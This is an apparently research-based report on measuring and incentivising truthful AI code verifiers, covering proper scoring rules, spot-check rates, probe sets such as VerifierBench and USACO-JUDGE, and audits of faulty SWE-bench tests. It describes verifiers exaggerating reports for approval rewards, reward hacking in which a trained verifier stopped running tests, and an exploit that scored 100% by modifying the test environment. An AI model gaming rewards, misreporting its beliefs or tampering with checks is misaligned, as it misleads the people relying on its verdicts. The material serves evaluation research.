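Sometimes the scorer can't deduct the benefit but can choose how the decision depends on the report. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an agent that earns a proper score and also benefits from approval. They prove that a decision maker who wants to approve exactly the cases above some standard can't also make truthful reporting the agent's best strategy.

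Suppose a user wants to accept programs that are at least 50% likely to be correct. The verifier gains 0.2 from each acceptance, and its Brier score has a weight of 1. In a batch where 60% of programs are correct, the running example's verifier assigns a program a 0.82 probability of being correct after a "pass" signal and 0.18 after a "fail" signal. If it reports 0.5 instead of 0.18 after a "fail" signal, its expected Brier score worsens by 0.32², or about 0.10. This is less than the 0.2 it gains from the acceptance, so the verifier benefits from exaggerating.

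The user could make the decision less abrupt by accepting each program with a probability equal to the report. The verifier's best report is then 0.1 above its belief, unless that would exceed 1, and the user can subtract 0.1 to recover the belief. But a program with an 18% chance of being correct would still be accepted 28% of the time. In general, a straight-line approval rule distorts reports predictably but can't separate good cases from bad ones.

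A better option is to set the cutoff so high that only a verifier with a belief above 0.5 finds it worth reaching. Under the Brier score, the right cutoff is:

desired standard + √(B/η) = 0.5 + √0.2 = 0.95

Raising its report to 0.95 lowers the verifier's expected score by about 0.59 after a "fail" signal, more than the benefit of 0.2, but by only 0.016 after a "pass" signal. The user therefore accepts the right programs even though the verifier exaggerates. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this works for any distribution of beliefs and, with a suitably adjusted formula, for any strictly proper score. A gradual rule also works if it is steep enough. In this example, the probability of acceptance could rise linearly from 0 at a report of 0.72 to 1 at 0.95.

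The reports become less useful, because every belief between 0.5 and 0.95 leads to a report of 0.95. This matters to someone who uses the probability to decide how much more testing to do, but not to someone who only decides whether to merge the program. Charging the agent exactly what approval is worth, as in the first step of the audited mechanism, would restore truthful reports. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, it wouldn't improve the approval decisions if a suitable cutoff already exists.

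Such a cutoff doesn't always exist. For a standard of 0.5, the benefit must be at most 0.25 times the weight of the Brier score, since otherwise the cutoff would be above 1. With the values in the web-retrieval experiments (B = η = 1), no cutoff would work for any standard above 0. The scorer would have to increase the weight of the Brier score or switch to the logarithmic score, which always has a suitable cutoff because its penalties are unlimited.

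The method also depends on the verifier exaggerating when that raises its payoff, and about half of the eligible models in the unaided test didn't. A verifier that honestly reported 0.82 would fall short of the 0.95 cutoff, and the user would reject a program that should have been accepted. Raising the cutoff therefore works better with a verifier that reliably maximises its payoff than with today's prompted models.

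The paper describes other escapes, each with a drawback. The user can make the decision without the report, but then loses the information in it. An outside authority could enforce truthful reports, but it would need a way to identify false ones. Comparing many reporters could reveal a suspicious number of reports exactly at the cutoff, but this doesn't by itself remove the incentive.

### Checking higher claims more often

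A supplier can also make claims about the verifier itself, such as its balanced accuracy, and earn more for a higher claim. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) study a similar problem in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*. In their setting, students report their own exam scores and a teacher can retest some of the students. The researchers look for rules under which honesty is always a best strategy and an honest student never gets less than the deserved grade.

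If a retest reveals the exact score, the teacher can set a minimum grade and give it without a check to anyone who claims that grade or less. A student who claims more gets the claimed grade unless a check shows that the claim is false. If the only penalty is a grade of 0, the checking probability is:

(claimed grade - minimum grade) / claimed grade

With a minimum of 0.5, the teacher checks 17% of the students who claim 0.6 and 44% of those who claim 0.9. A student who falsely claims 0.9 then expects 0.56 × 0.9, or 0.5, which is no better than the minimum. If the teacher could also impose a fine of 1, checking 21% of the claims of 0.9 would be enough.

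The paper proves that no other rule with the same guarantees and maximum penalty does better on both the number of checks and the average amount by which grades exceed what students deserve. But students who deserve less than the minimum get too high a grade. Without fines, if some students deserve a grade of 0, the teacher has to check everyone or give someone too high a grade.

A probe set measures a verifier's accuracy only approximately, so an exact check would punish many honest suppliers. For noisy checks, Meir and colleagues make the average payment behave like a proper score. In their simplest rule, the scorer checks a claim t with probability t and pays:

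- t + 0.25 if there is no check
- 2s - 0.75 if a check measures an accuracy of s

For a supplier whose verifier has real accuracy a, the average payment is 0.25 + 2at - t², which is highest at t = a. This rule needs many checks. For example, it checks a verifier 80% of the time if its accuracy is 0.8. It also requires negative payments and overpays a perfect verifier by 0.25. The researchers conjecture that without fines, no valid rule for noisy checks can beat a mixture of checking everyone and paying everyone the maximum.

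### A code verifier with a stake in acceptance

An outside benefit also increases the number of spot checks a code verifier needs. In the earlier example with a balanced batch, a verifier that checked honestly gained 0.6 for each spot-checked program and lost 0.02 for every program, so the minimum spot-check rate was 1 in 30.

Suppose the verifier also earns B whenever it passes a program. An honest verifier passes 60% of this batch, while one that always says "pass" collects the benefit on the other 40% too. If the scorer checks a share p of the programs, honesty pays only if:

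0.6p ≥ 0.02 + 0.4B

A benefit B of 0.05 doubles the minimum rate to 1 in 15, and a benefit of 0.5 raises it to 37%. The scorer could instead deduct B for every "pass", which would bring the minimum back to 1 in 30.

If the benefit comes from a reward that the verifier shares with the code's author, the developer can exclude the verifier from that reward. The problem is harder when one company sells both a coding agent and a verifier, because acceptance of the agent's code may bring the company future sales whose value an outside scorer can't estimate to within 5%. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) show that a designer could in theory learn AI agents' preferences by scoring their reports about each other, then cancel their private payoffs. This result requires unlimited rewards and agents with distinct beliefs about each other, and the researchers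 treat it as a benchmark rather than a practical scheme.

The closest experiment on code is by Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model together. One wrote Python programs or declined to answer, and the other, the auditor, could write a test to expose a bug. Trusted tests determined whether each program was correct, and both models' rewards depended on the combined outcome, such as a caught bug, a missed bug or a false alarm. A controller tried eight sets of rewards and favoured those that led to the best outcomes on separate problems.

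The share of responses that were incorrect programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, but stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards. On 400 new problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming tasks, the share was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for one of the fixed-reward systems. But the author model declined more of these problems and solved fewer overall than that system. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

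These results show that rewards can change how a code author and its auditor behave together, but they don't measure whether the auditor reported its beliefs truthfully. The auditor never stated a probability, and its rewards came from programs with trusted tests rather than from hidden probes among unlabelled tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't test proper scoring on hidden probes, and no published study of code verifiers appears to have tested it.

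## Probe sets built from code benchmarks: from HumanEval to VerifierBench

Labelled programs usually come from coding benchmarks, which are collections of programming tasks with trusted tests. Researchers use these tests to grade models that write code, but a scorer can also use them to label programs and then grade a verifier against those labels.

The scorer asks several models to write the median function many times and runs the trusted tests on each version. The faulty version from the earlier example fails, so its label is "incorrect". The verifier receives the task and one version at a time, without the tests or the label, and gives a verdict. After doing this for many tasks, the scorer can calculate q1 (sensitivity) and q0 (specificity).

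### Choosing the programs

Ficek and colleagues compared generated tests with trained scorers on probe sets built this way from two older benchmarks, HumanEval (164 short Python problems) and MBPP (974 basic ones). A good model writes few incorrect programs for such easy problems, so the researchers prompted GPT-4o for both correct solutions and somewhat incorrect ones, suggesting errors such as ignoring the last element of a list. They discarded programs that failed completely because of crashes or syntax errors, and aimed to keep five per problem, with pass rates spread between 0 and 100%. Because a handful of tests gives unreliable labels, they also used extended versions of both benchmarks. The extended HumanEval averages 764 tests per problem, while the original has fewer than 10.

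They measured how well verifiers ranked the programs, which doesn't give q1 or q0. Suppose a model writes ten tests for a problem, and each has a 3% chance of expecting the wrong output. A correct program will usually pass at least nine and can still rank first. But if the verifier accepts only programs that pass all ten, it rejects 26% of correct programs (1 - 0.97¹⁰). Ranking is useful for choosing the best of several generated programs, but deciding whether to merge a single patch requires the error rates.

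Models wrote worse tests when they could see the program they were testing. They tended to treat its behaviour as right, even when warned in the prompt that it might be wrong. More tests helped. On the extended HumanEval, DeepSeek-R1 ranked the best program first in 83.8% of cases with ten tests and 91.6% with 25. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish between today's stronger models.

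An earlier set, *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024), did require verdicts. It contains 1,860 programs, fewer than 10% of them correct, selected from 16 models' attempts at 5,000 problems. In the easiest version, the verifier chose between "correct", "doesn't compile" and "has other errors". Always choosing "other errors" was right 81.2% of the time, slightly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 80.1%. On a measure that gives the three answers equal weight, however, Claude scored 51 out of 100 and the constant answer only 30. A constant answer can score well on plain accuracy, which is also why always passing was profitable in the earlier payment example.

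Newer sets use harder problems and subtler bugs. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues) pairs a good response with a bad one for code generation, code repair and test writing, and compares 26 judge models. Like the rankings, these pairs don't give separate error rates. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces USACO-JUDGE, which asks for a verdict on one program at a time. Its 900 C++ programs, written by five language models and five people, address 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. A third of the programs are correct, and the rest range from near-misses to programs that fail most of the official tests. The researchers reran the official tests on every program and kept only those whose scores did not change.

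### VerifierBench

VerifierBench, by Yin and colleagues, extends the method to AI agents, which may call software tools, change records in a simulated business or edit a code repository. An agent receives a task's instruction and environment and writes a verifier, a program that returns "pass" or "fail" for any attempted solution. The agent doesn't see the reference solution or the hidden cases. The researchers then run the verifier on all the cases for that task.

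The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks. The verifier checks tool calls in 95 of the tasks, and it checks a sequence of actions or the resulting state of the environment in another 80. The remaining 47 are code changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects.

| Hidden cases | Number | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | Pass |
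| Other valid solutions | 1,344 | Pass |
| Ordinary errors, such as incomplete solutions | 2,629 | Fail |
| Attempts to fool the verifier | 798 | Fail |

The score is Youden's J multiplied by 100. Yin and colleagues calculate q1 and q0 for each task and average them over tasks, so every task counts equally, however many cases it has. A verifier that crashes or returns no verdict gets no credit for that case.

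A probe set can expose a bad verifier only if it contains the right kinds of cases, so the researchers checked that every task would expose three trivial verifiers. The table shows how these verifiers would score on a task with one reference solution, eight other valid solutions and eight invalid ones.

| Trivial verifier | q1 | q0 | J | Cases that expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | Invalid solutions |
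| Rejects everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | Valid solutions |
| Accepts only the reference solution | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 | The other valid solutions |

Without the eight alternative solutions, a verifier that accepts only the reference would have a J of 1, the same as a perfect verifier.

The researchers also used mutation testing, disabling or altering one check at a time in each benchmark's own verifier, such as the check for a required argument. Each change had to alter the verdict on at least one hidden case, because otherwise the set couldn't detect a verifier with that gap. The final set detected all 1,410 changes. The remaining checks on the probe set compare the labels with the verdicts of the benchmark's own verifier, repeat each run to see if the verdict changes, trace every verdict to the exact case and verifier version, and look for identical inputs with opposite labels. The researchers dropped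 45 of the initial 267 tasks because of defects in the original benchmarks. They acknowledge that a label can still be wrong even if it agrees with the benchmark's own verifier.

### Results by model

The table shows a selection of the 19 models, all using the same agent software.

| Model | q1, all tasks | q0, all tasks | J, all tasks | q1, code | q0, code | J, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
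| GPT-6 Astra | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.79 | -0.09 |
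| GPT-5.1 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.94 | -0.06 |

(A negative J here doesn't necessarily mean that reversing the verdicts would help, because missing verdicts lower both rates.)

All 19 models wrote verifiers that rejected valid solutions more often than they accepted invalid ones. On code tasks, the verifiers accepted an average of 40% of valid solutions (q1) and rejected an average of 91% of invalid ones (q0). The pattern was weaker for tool calls, where eight models had a higher q1 than q0. *Veritas* (2026), which tests a system for generating verifiers, describes the same tendency. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the system's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

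On the code tasks, 17 of the 19 models accepted none of the attempts to fool the verifier, but their J values ranged from -0.26 to 0.77. GPT-5.1 was one of the 17, and its verifiers accepted no valid patches either.

The rates also depend on the agent software. Claude Code raised the J of Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.54 to 0.66, the highest of any combination tested, while Codex lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.53 to 0.26. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews earlier studies of code judges and likewise finds that verdicts depend on the model, the form of the task and the prompt. A scorer should therefore measure the complete system it plans to use.

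### How one mistake rejects nine valid solutions

In one banking task, an agent had to submit a credit card application and record the reason for closing an account. The rules allowed it to look up the customer's past disputes, which changes nothing in the bank's records. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that rejected any solution using a tool outside a list of permitted tools, and it left the dispute lookup tool off that list even though the tool was on the public list. All nine valid solutions in the hidden set looked up the disputes, so the verifier rejected them without running them, on the grounds that they made an unsupported change.

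Astra had tried to test its verifier on its own valid solution, but that solution didn't include the query, so the test couldn't have revealed the mistake. The test also failed because Astra had used up its allowed runs in the environment. It submitted the verifier anyway and acknowledged that it hadn't finished checking whether a valid solution would pass.

A similar mistake occurred on a code task about a bug in Django's database queries. Astra's verifier rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to protect the test files. But Django keeps ordinary source code in some of those files, and all four valid patches changed one of them. Astra's own test patch changed a different file and passed. With different agent software, the same model wrote a verifier that protected the test files without this ban. It accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid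 ones, so the ban wasn't needed to catch the errors.

Across nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections (valid solutions that received a "fail") came from verifiers that rejected every case for a task. In a separate batch of runs, even Astra's verifiers accepted every valid solution on 123 tasks, none on 76 and some on only 23. The sensitivity of about 0.64 in that batch therefore mostly reflects verifiers that accepted all or none of the valid solutions to their task.

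This clustering makes the estimates less precise. If the verdicts on all 1,566 valid solutions were independent, the standard error of q1 would be about 0.012. Since verdicts on the same task nearly always agree, it is closer to 0.03, as if there were only one valid solution per task. For the 47 code tasks it is about 0.06, so Kimi K3's lead of 0.01 over Astra on code could easily be due to chance. A scorer with a limited budget should therefore use a few probes on each of many tasks.

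### Reading code and running it

The verifiers in VerifierBench are programs that can run the code they judge. A model that only reads the code often misses small mistakes. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code completion, reviewed 50 cases in which a judge that couldn't run code gave a wrong score. The score was too high in 31 of them, and 19 of those 31 involved subtle errors such as a wrong boundary or variable.

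Picking out the correct program is harder when the incorrect ones are nearly right. The best verifier trained by Venkatkrishna and colleagues chose the correct program from a list 88.0% of the time when the others passed at most half of the tests. Its accuracy fell to 66.8% when the others passed 70% to 90% of the tests, where guessing would give about 32%. Accuracy was higher, at 83.7%, on programs written by stronger models, so how close the incorrect programs were to passing mattered more than which model wrote them.

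Deng and colleagues compared verifiers that only read the code with verifiers that could also run it. They also trained their own verifier, Arbiter, from Qwen3.6-35B. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on USACO-JUDGE.

| Verifier | Runs code? | Easier problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | No | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Yes | 85.6% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 74.9% | 68.7% |
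| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 96.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 94.8% | 82.4% |
| Arbiter | Yes | 94.2% | 84.5% |
| Always "fail" | No | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Running code helped both models greatly on the easier problems. On the harder ones it helped DeepSeek but not Qwen, which did slightly worse than always answering "fail". The best model without tools was right on 90.8% of the harder programs, more than Arbiter, so a strong model that only reads code can beat a weaker verifier that runs it. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* also finds that test writing and direct prediction both do poorly on harder problems, and that combining them works better than either alone.

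Another experiment shows why a probe set needs correct programs too. Deng and colleagues gave the verifiers 1,046 faulty programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests before other users found inputs that broke them. Without tools, Qwen rejected 87.6% of these programs but produced an input that broke the program in only 10.9% of cases. With tools, it rejected 67.4% and broke 31.5%. Because every program was faulty, a verifier that always said "fail" would score 100% on verdicts alone, so the higher rejection rate without tools doesn't by itself show that Qwen was better at detecting faults.

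Both of Arbiter's error rates on the harder problems can be calculated from its published figures. It accepted 161 of the 210 correct programs and 46 of the 420 incorrect ones, which gives q1 = 0.77, q0 = 0.89 and J = 0.66. This J is between the values for Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on VerifierBench's code tasks, but the comparison is loose because VerifierBench's invalid patches include unrepaired code and fixes with a required part missing, which are easier to reject than a contest program with one subtle bug.

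### Scores from token probabilities

A verifier can also give a graded score without stating one. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies judges of reasoning, reads a score from these probabilities at the point where the judge is about to give its verdict:

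score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

P(yes) is the total probability of all tokens that mean "yes", such as "yes" and "Yes", and P(no) is the total for "no". If P(yes) is 0.60, P(no) is 0.15 and unrelated tokens account for the rest, the score is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. A verifier that outputs only a yes-or-no verdict would output "yes" for scores of both 0.55 and 0.99.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a 20-level scale. The score is the average level, weighted by the probability the model gives each. Suppose a model gives level 16 a probability of 0.5, level 18 a probability of 0.3 and level 10 a probability of 0.2. An ordinary judge would report 16, the most likely level, but the weighted average is 15.4, or 0.76 when rescaled from 0 to 1. The method also averages over repeated runs and over separate questions about the requirements, the output and signs of errors.

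The main benefit is fewer ties. When Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, whole-number scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons and weighted averages never did. For one pair of attempts to speed up a database query, the researchers repeated the comparison 100 times:

| Score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Incorrect attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely of 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
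| Average over 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average over 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary judge would choose the correct attempt about 56 times if a coin toss settled each tie. The averages therefore keep useful information that the whole numbers lose, but they also turn some ties into wrong choices. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing among three patches by the graded score solved 78.2% of tasks. Random choice would have solved 76.1% and perfect choice 84.4%, so the method achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over random choice.

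None of this shows that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of programs scored 0.80 are correct. A verifier that gives every correct program 0.9 and every incorrect one 0.8 ranks them perfectly. On balanced probes, however, its average Brier score, computed as one minus the squared error, is only 0.675, less than the 0.75 it would get by always reporting 0.5. Kwok and colleagues call their finer scores "better-calibrated" because the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect attempts grew relative to its variation, from 0.775 to 0.799. This ratio measures how well the scores separate the attempts, not whether they match the chance of being correct.

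*Functional Entropy* (2026) measures the calibration of confidence scores for generated code, although its token probabilities appear to come from the model that wrote the code, not from a separate verifier. The average gap between confidence and accuracy varied widely between scoring methods and exceeded 0.70 in several cases with SQL. Methods that checked whether different generated programs behaved alike were usually better calibrated, with gaps often below 0.20.

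A scorer with labelled probes can correct a badly calibrated score. If 130 of the 200 probes with scores near 0.80 are correct, the scorer can read 0.80 as 0.65. As with stated probabilities, it must then adjust the odds if the base rate of correct programs differs between the probes and the user's programs. Correcting the score requires enough probes at each level of the score and access to the token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

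### When the verdict earns a reward

These probe sets measure q1 and q0 for verifiers that gain nothing from their verdicts, so the rates don't show what the same models would report if a "pass" benefited them.

Arbiter's training shows how a reward can change a code verifier's behaviour. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the verifier only for giving the right verdict. The average reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. Only 15% of the 20,000 training programs were correct, so a verifier could be right 85% of the time by always saying "fail". The reward therefore did little to encourage running tests.

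The final reward is 1 for correctly accepting a program. Correctly rejecting one earns at most 0.20, or about 1 if the verifier also supplies an input that breaks the program. This rewards finding bugs, but a truthful verdict doesn't always earn the most. Suppose the verifier finds no such input and estimates a 30% chance that the program is correct. Accepting it would earn 0.30 on average, more than the verifier could earn by rejecting it.

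Deng and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 for each incorrect program that the verifier accepted. In the same example, accepting would then lose 0.05 on average, so rejecting would score higher. On the harder problems, q0 rose from 0.89 to 0.93, but q1 fell from 0.77 to 0.63, which lowered J from 0.66 to 0.55. The final version of Arbiter doesn't use the penalty. The two runs don't show whether the penalty changed what the verifier found or only what it reported.

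A scorer could separate these effects by freezing the verifier's test results and notes, then asking for its verdict with and without a benefit for passing the program. Zhou and colleagues used the same method for web retrieval. A rise in q1 and a fall in q0 would show that the benefit had changed the reports.

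## When the known answer is wrong: audits of SWE-bench and other code benchmarks

The probe sets in the previous section take their labels from test suites, which can mislabel a program in two ways. Weak tests accept incorrect code. If the trusted tests for the median function contain only lists of odd length, the faulty version from the earlier example passes them all and gets the label "correct". Tests can also be too narrow, rejecting correct code because it lacks something the task never required. For example, if the tests call a helper function that the task never mentions, a correct median function without that helper gets the label "incorrect".

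A scorer who uses such labels rewards the wrong verdict on both programs. Several audits of code benchmarks show how common the two errors are.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench builds each task from a bug report on GitHub and the code change that resolved it. The tests come from the same change and were written to check that particular fix, so they may reject other valid fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a subset of SWE-bench that people had screened for such problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. According to *Veritas*, the reviewers flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total before choosing the final 500.

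The screening missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. OpenAI calls these tests narrow.
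- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task description didn't mention. OpenAI calls these tests wide, but they also fail right code.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but the breakdown clearly supports this only for the first two groups, which total 54.3%.

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before any test runs. A wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original change fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

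The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and narrow tests cause failures. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the 500, and nobody audited the rest in the same way. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this kind of selection in SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training coding agents. In one sample, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that it sometimes solved.

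To find these tests, Zhang and colleagues had two language models compare each check with the bug report. If either model suspected a problem, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the report and ran the tests on it. The researchers counted a flaw only if the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable. They found a flaw in 55% of 2,001 tasks. Running the tests shows that they reject the alternative fix, but not that the fix is correct. Two of the researchers examined 45 of the suspected checks without seeing the verdicts, and agreed that 33 required something that neither the report nor the existing code settled.

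OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The true number could be higher, because the reviewers didn't examine tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

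OpenAI also has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people use. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated benchmark, whose solutions have leaked into training data, can make rival models look better. But a later revision, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), supports the view that the original SWE-bench Pro had widespread problems. It repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, or 66% in total. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because the repairs also covered less serious faults. In the final round, the engineers checked directly for narrow tests by accepting a repair only after a new solution, written from the edited instructions alone, had passed the hidden tests.

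A label can also depend on the environment in which the tests run. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reran the reference patches for 80 of the original SWE-bench Pro tasks and reproduced the expected result on 75. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) found two reference patches that failed in every run, possibly because the researchers had disabled network access. A scorer who builds probes in such an environment would label even the reference patch "incorrect".

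### Wrong code that passes

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the opposite error, wrong patches that pass the tests. They had two models judge 1,854 different patches that had passed. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models called it incorrect and a script confirmed that it broke something. The script had to give the same output for the original code and the reference fix, but a different output for the patch. By this standard, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. For another 37.3%, at least one model didn't call the patch correct, but the researchers couldn't confirm an error.

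The method detects only patches that break existing behaviour, so it misses incomplete fixes. It may also raise some false alarms. When two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the patches it had counted as wrong, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other agreed on 12.

A label can also be wrong because the submitted code manipulated the test results. *Veritas* cites an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The exploit worked because the official verifiers ran their tests in an environment that the submitted code could modify, and relied on the output.

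### The five gates in Veritas

Veritas generates verifiers, and its developers needed reliable labels to score them, so they tested each benchmark's official verifier on candidates whose correctness they knew in advance. The reference solution should pass, and so should an equivalent solution made by adding something harmless. An attempt that does nothing should fail, as should a near-miss made by removing a step or slightly changing a value.

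They certify a task if its candidates get through five gates:

1. The official verifier accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some candidates and rejects others, which rules out a constant verdict.
3. If the researchers delete one of its checks, at least one candidate reveals the deletion, as in VerifierBench's screening.
4. A person reviews every candidate whose verdict differs from the intended label, and decides whether the candidate or the verifier is at fault.
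5. Three runs give the same verdicts.

If the verifier is at fault, the researchers record a defect and don't use that verdict as a label. They ran all five gates only on SWE-bench Verified and on τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents. On Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, they ran the first, second and fourth gates.

On SWE-bench Verified, 138 of 140 tasks qualified, and the other two gave different verdicts on repeated runs. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit because the only candidates for these tasks were the reference patch, an empty patch and the reference patch with one line missing. None was an alternative correct fix, so the narrow pylint test would pass every gate. *Veritas* describes certification as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy label.

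The same approach exposed defects in six benchmarks' official verifiers. The table leaves out tasks that the researchers couldn't run properly.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long coding tasks) | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference patch with a piece removed |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 82 | 27 accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
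| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept a near-miss; in 24 more, doing nothing passes the database check |
| Terminal-Bench | 33 | 6 accept a defective output |
| TB-Science | 39 | 3 accept a defective output |
| MCP-Atlas (use of software tools) | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |

*Veritas* calls DeepSWE's hand-written checks the strongest official verifiers it examined. For each task, the researchers removed one block of changed lines at a time from the reference patch and ran the checks. On 36 of the 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches received full marks. When they removed single lines instead, this happened on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation.

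Some of the removed blocks may also have been unnecessary. On Terminal-Bench, 44 shortened or altered versions of the reference solutions passed the official tests, and the researchers found that 34 of them still met every requirement. *Veritas* doesn't report a similar review for DeepSWE, so 36 may be too high. The figure also counts tasks with at least one undetected omission, so it doesn't measure the share of wrong programs that pass.

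For Agents' Last Exam, a language model read the official verifiers' source code and reported 723 possible defects. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 survived. The researchers ran counterexamples for 70 of these, which confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution itself didn't get full marks. One verifier searched an analysis script for five text patterns but never ran the script, so a single line with no effect could satisfy it.

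*Veritas* concludes that official verifiers are more often too lenient than too strict, whereas OpenAI found mostly tests that were too strict. The difference is partly due to their methods, because damaging a reference solution reveals weak tests and reviewing tasks that models fail reveals narrow ones.

### What wrong labels do to q1 and q0

Suppose 500 of 1,000 probes are correct and 500 are incorrect, and that the running example's verifier (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7) makes mistakes unrelated to those of the tests. If weak tests pass all the correct programs and 20% of the incorrect ones, 600 programs are labeled "correct", including 100 that are wrong. The verifier passes 450 of the 500 correct programs and 30 of the 100 mislabeled ones, so its measured sensitivity is 480/600, or 0.80. Its measured specificity is still 0.70, because all 400 programs labeled "incorrect" really are wrong.

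If narrow tests instead fail 20% of the correct programs, 600 programs are labeled incorrect, including 100 that are correct. The verifier rejects 350 of the 500 incorrect programs and 10 of the 100 mislabeled ones, so its measured specificity drops to 360/600, or 0.60.

| Test suite | Measured q1 | Measured q0 | Measured J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Passes 20% of incorrect programs | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
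| Fails 20% of correct programs | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

A verifier looks too strict when it rejects wrong patches that weak tests pass, and too lenient when it accepts correct patches that narrow tests fail. Narrow tests may have affected the study by Shen and colleagues, because the bug reports may not have required the tested behaviour for over half of the patches labelled wrong. If some of those patches were acceptable, the reviewers' specificity was higher than measured.

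Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking. With the weak tests in the table's second row, a verifier that never makes a mistake has a measured q1 of 500/600, or 0.83, because it rejects the 100 wrong programs that pass the tests. A verifier that reruns the same tests accepts a fifth of all wrong programs, but its measured q1 and q0 are both 1, so a scorer choosing by measured J would pick it over the perfect verifier.

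The same problem affects payments. On these probes, the balanced payment is 1/0.6, or 1.67, for matching the label "correct" and 1/0.4, or 2.50, for matching "incorrect". Suppose a verifier notices the bug in the median function that the odd-length tests miss. It earns 1.67 if it reports "pass" and nothing if it reports "fail".

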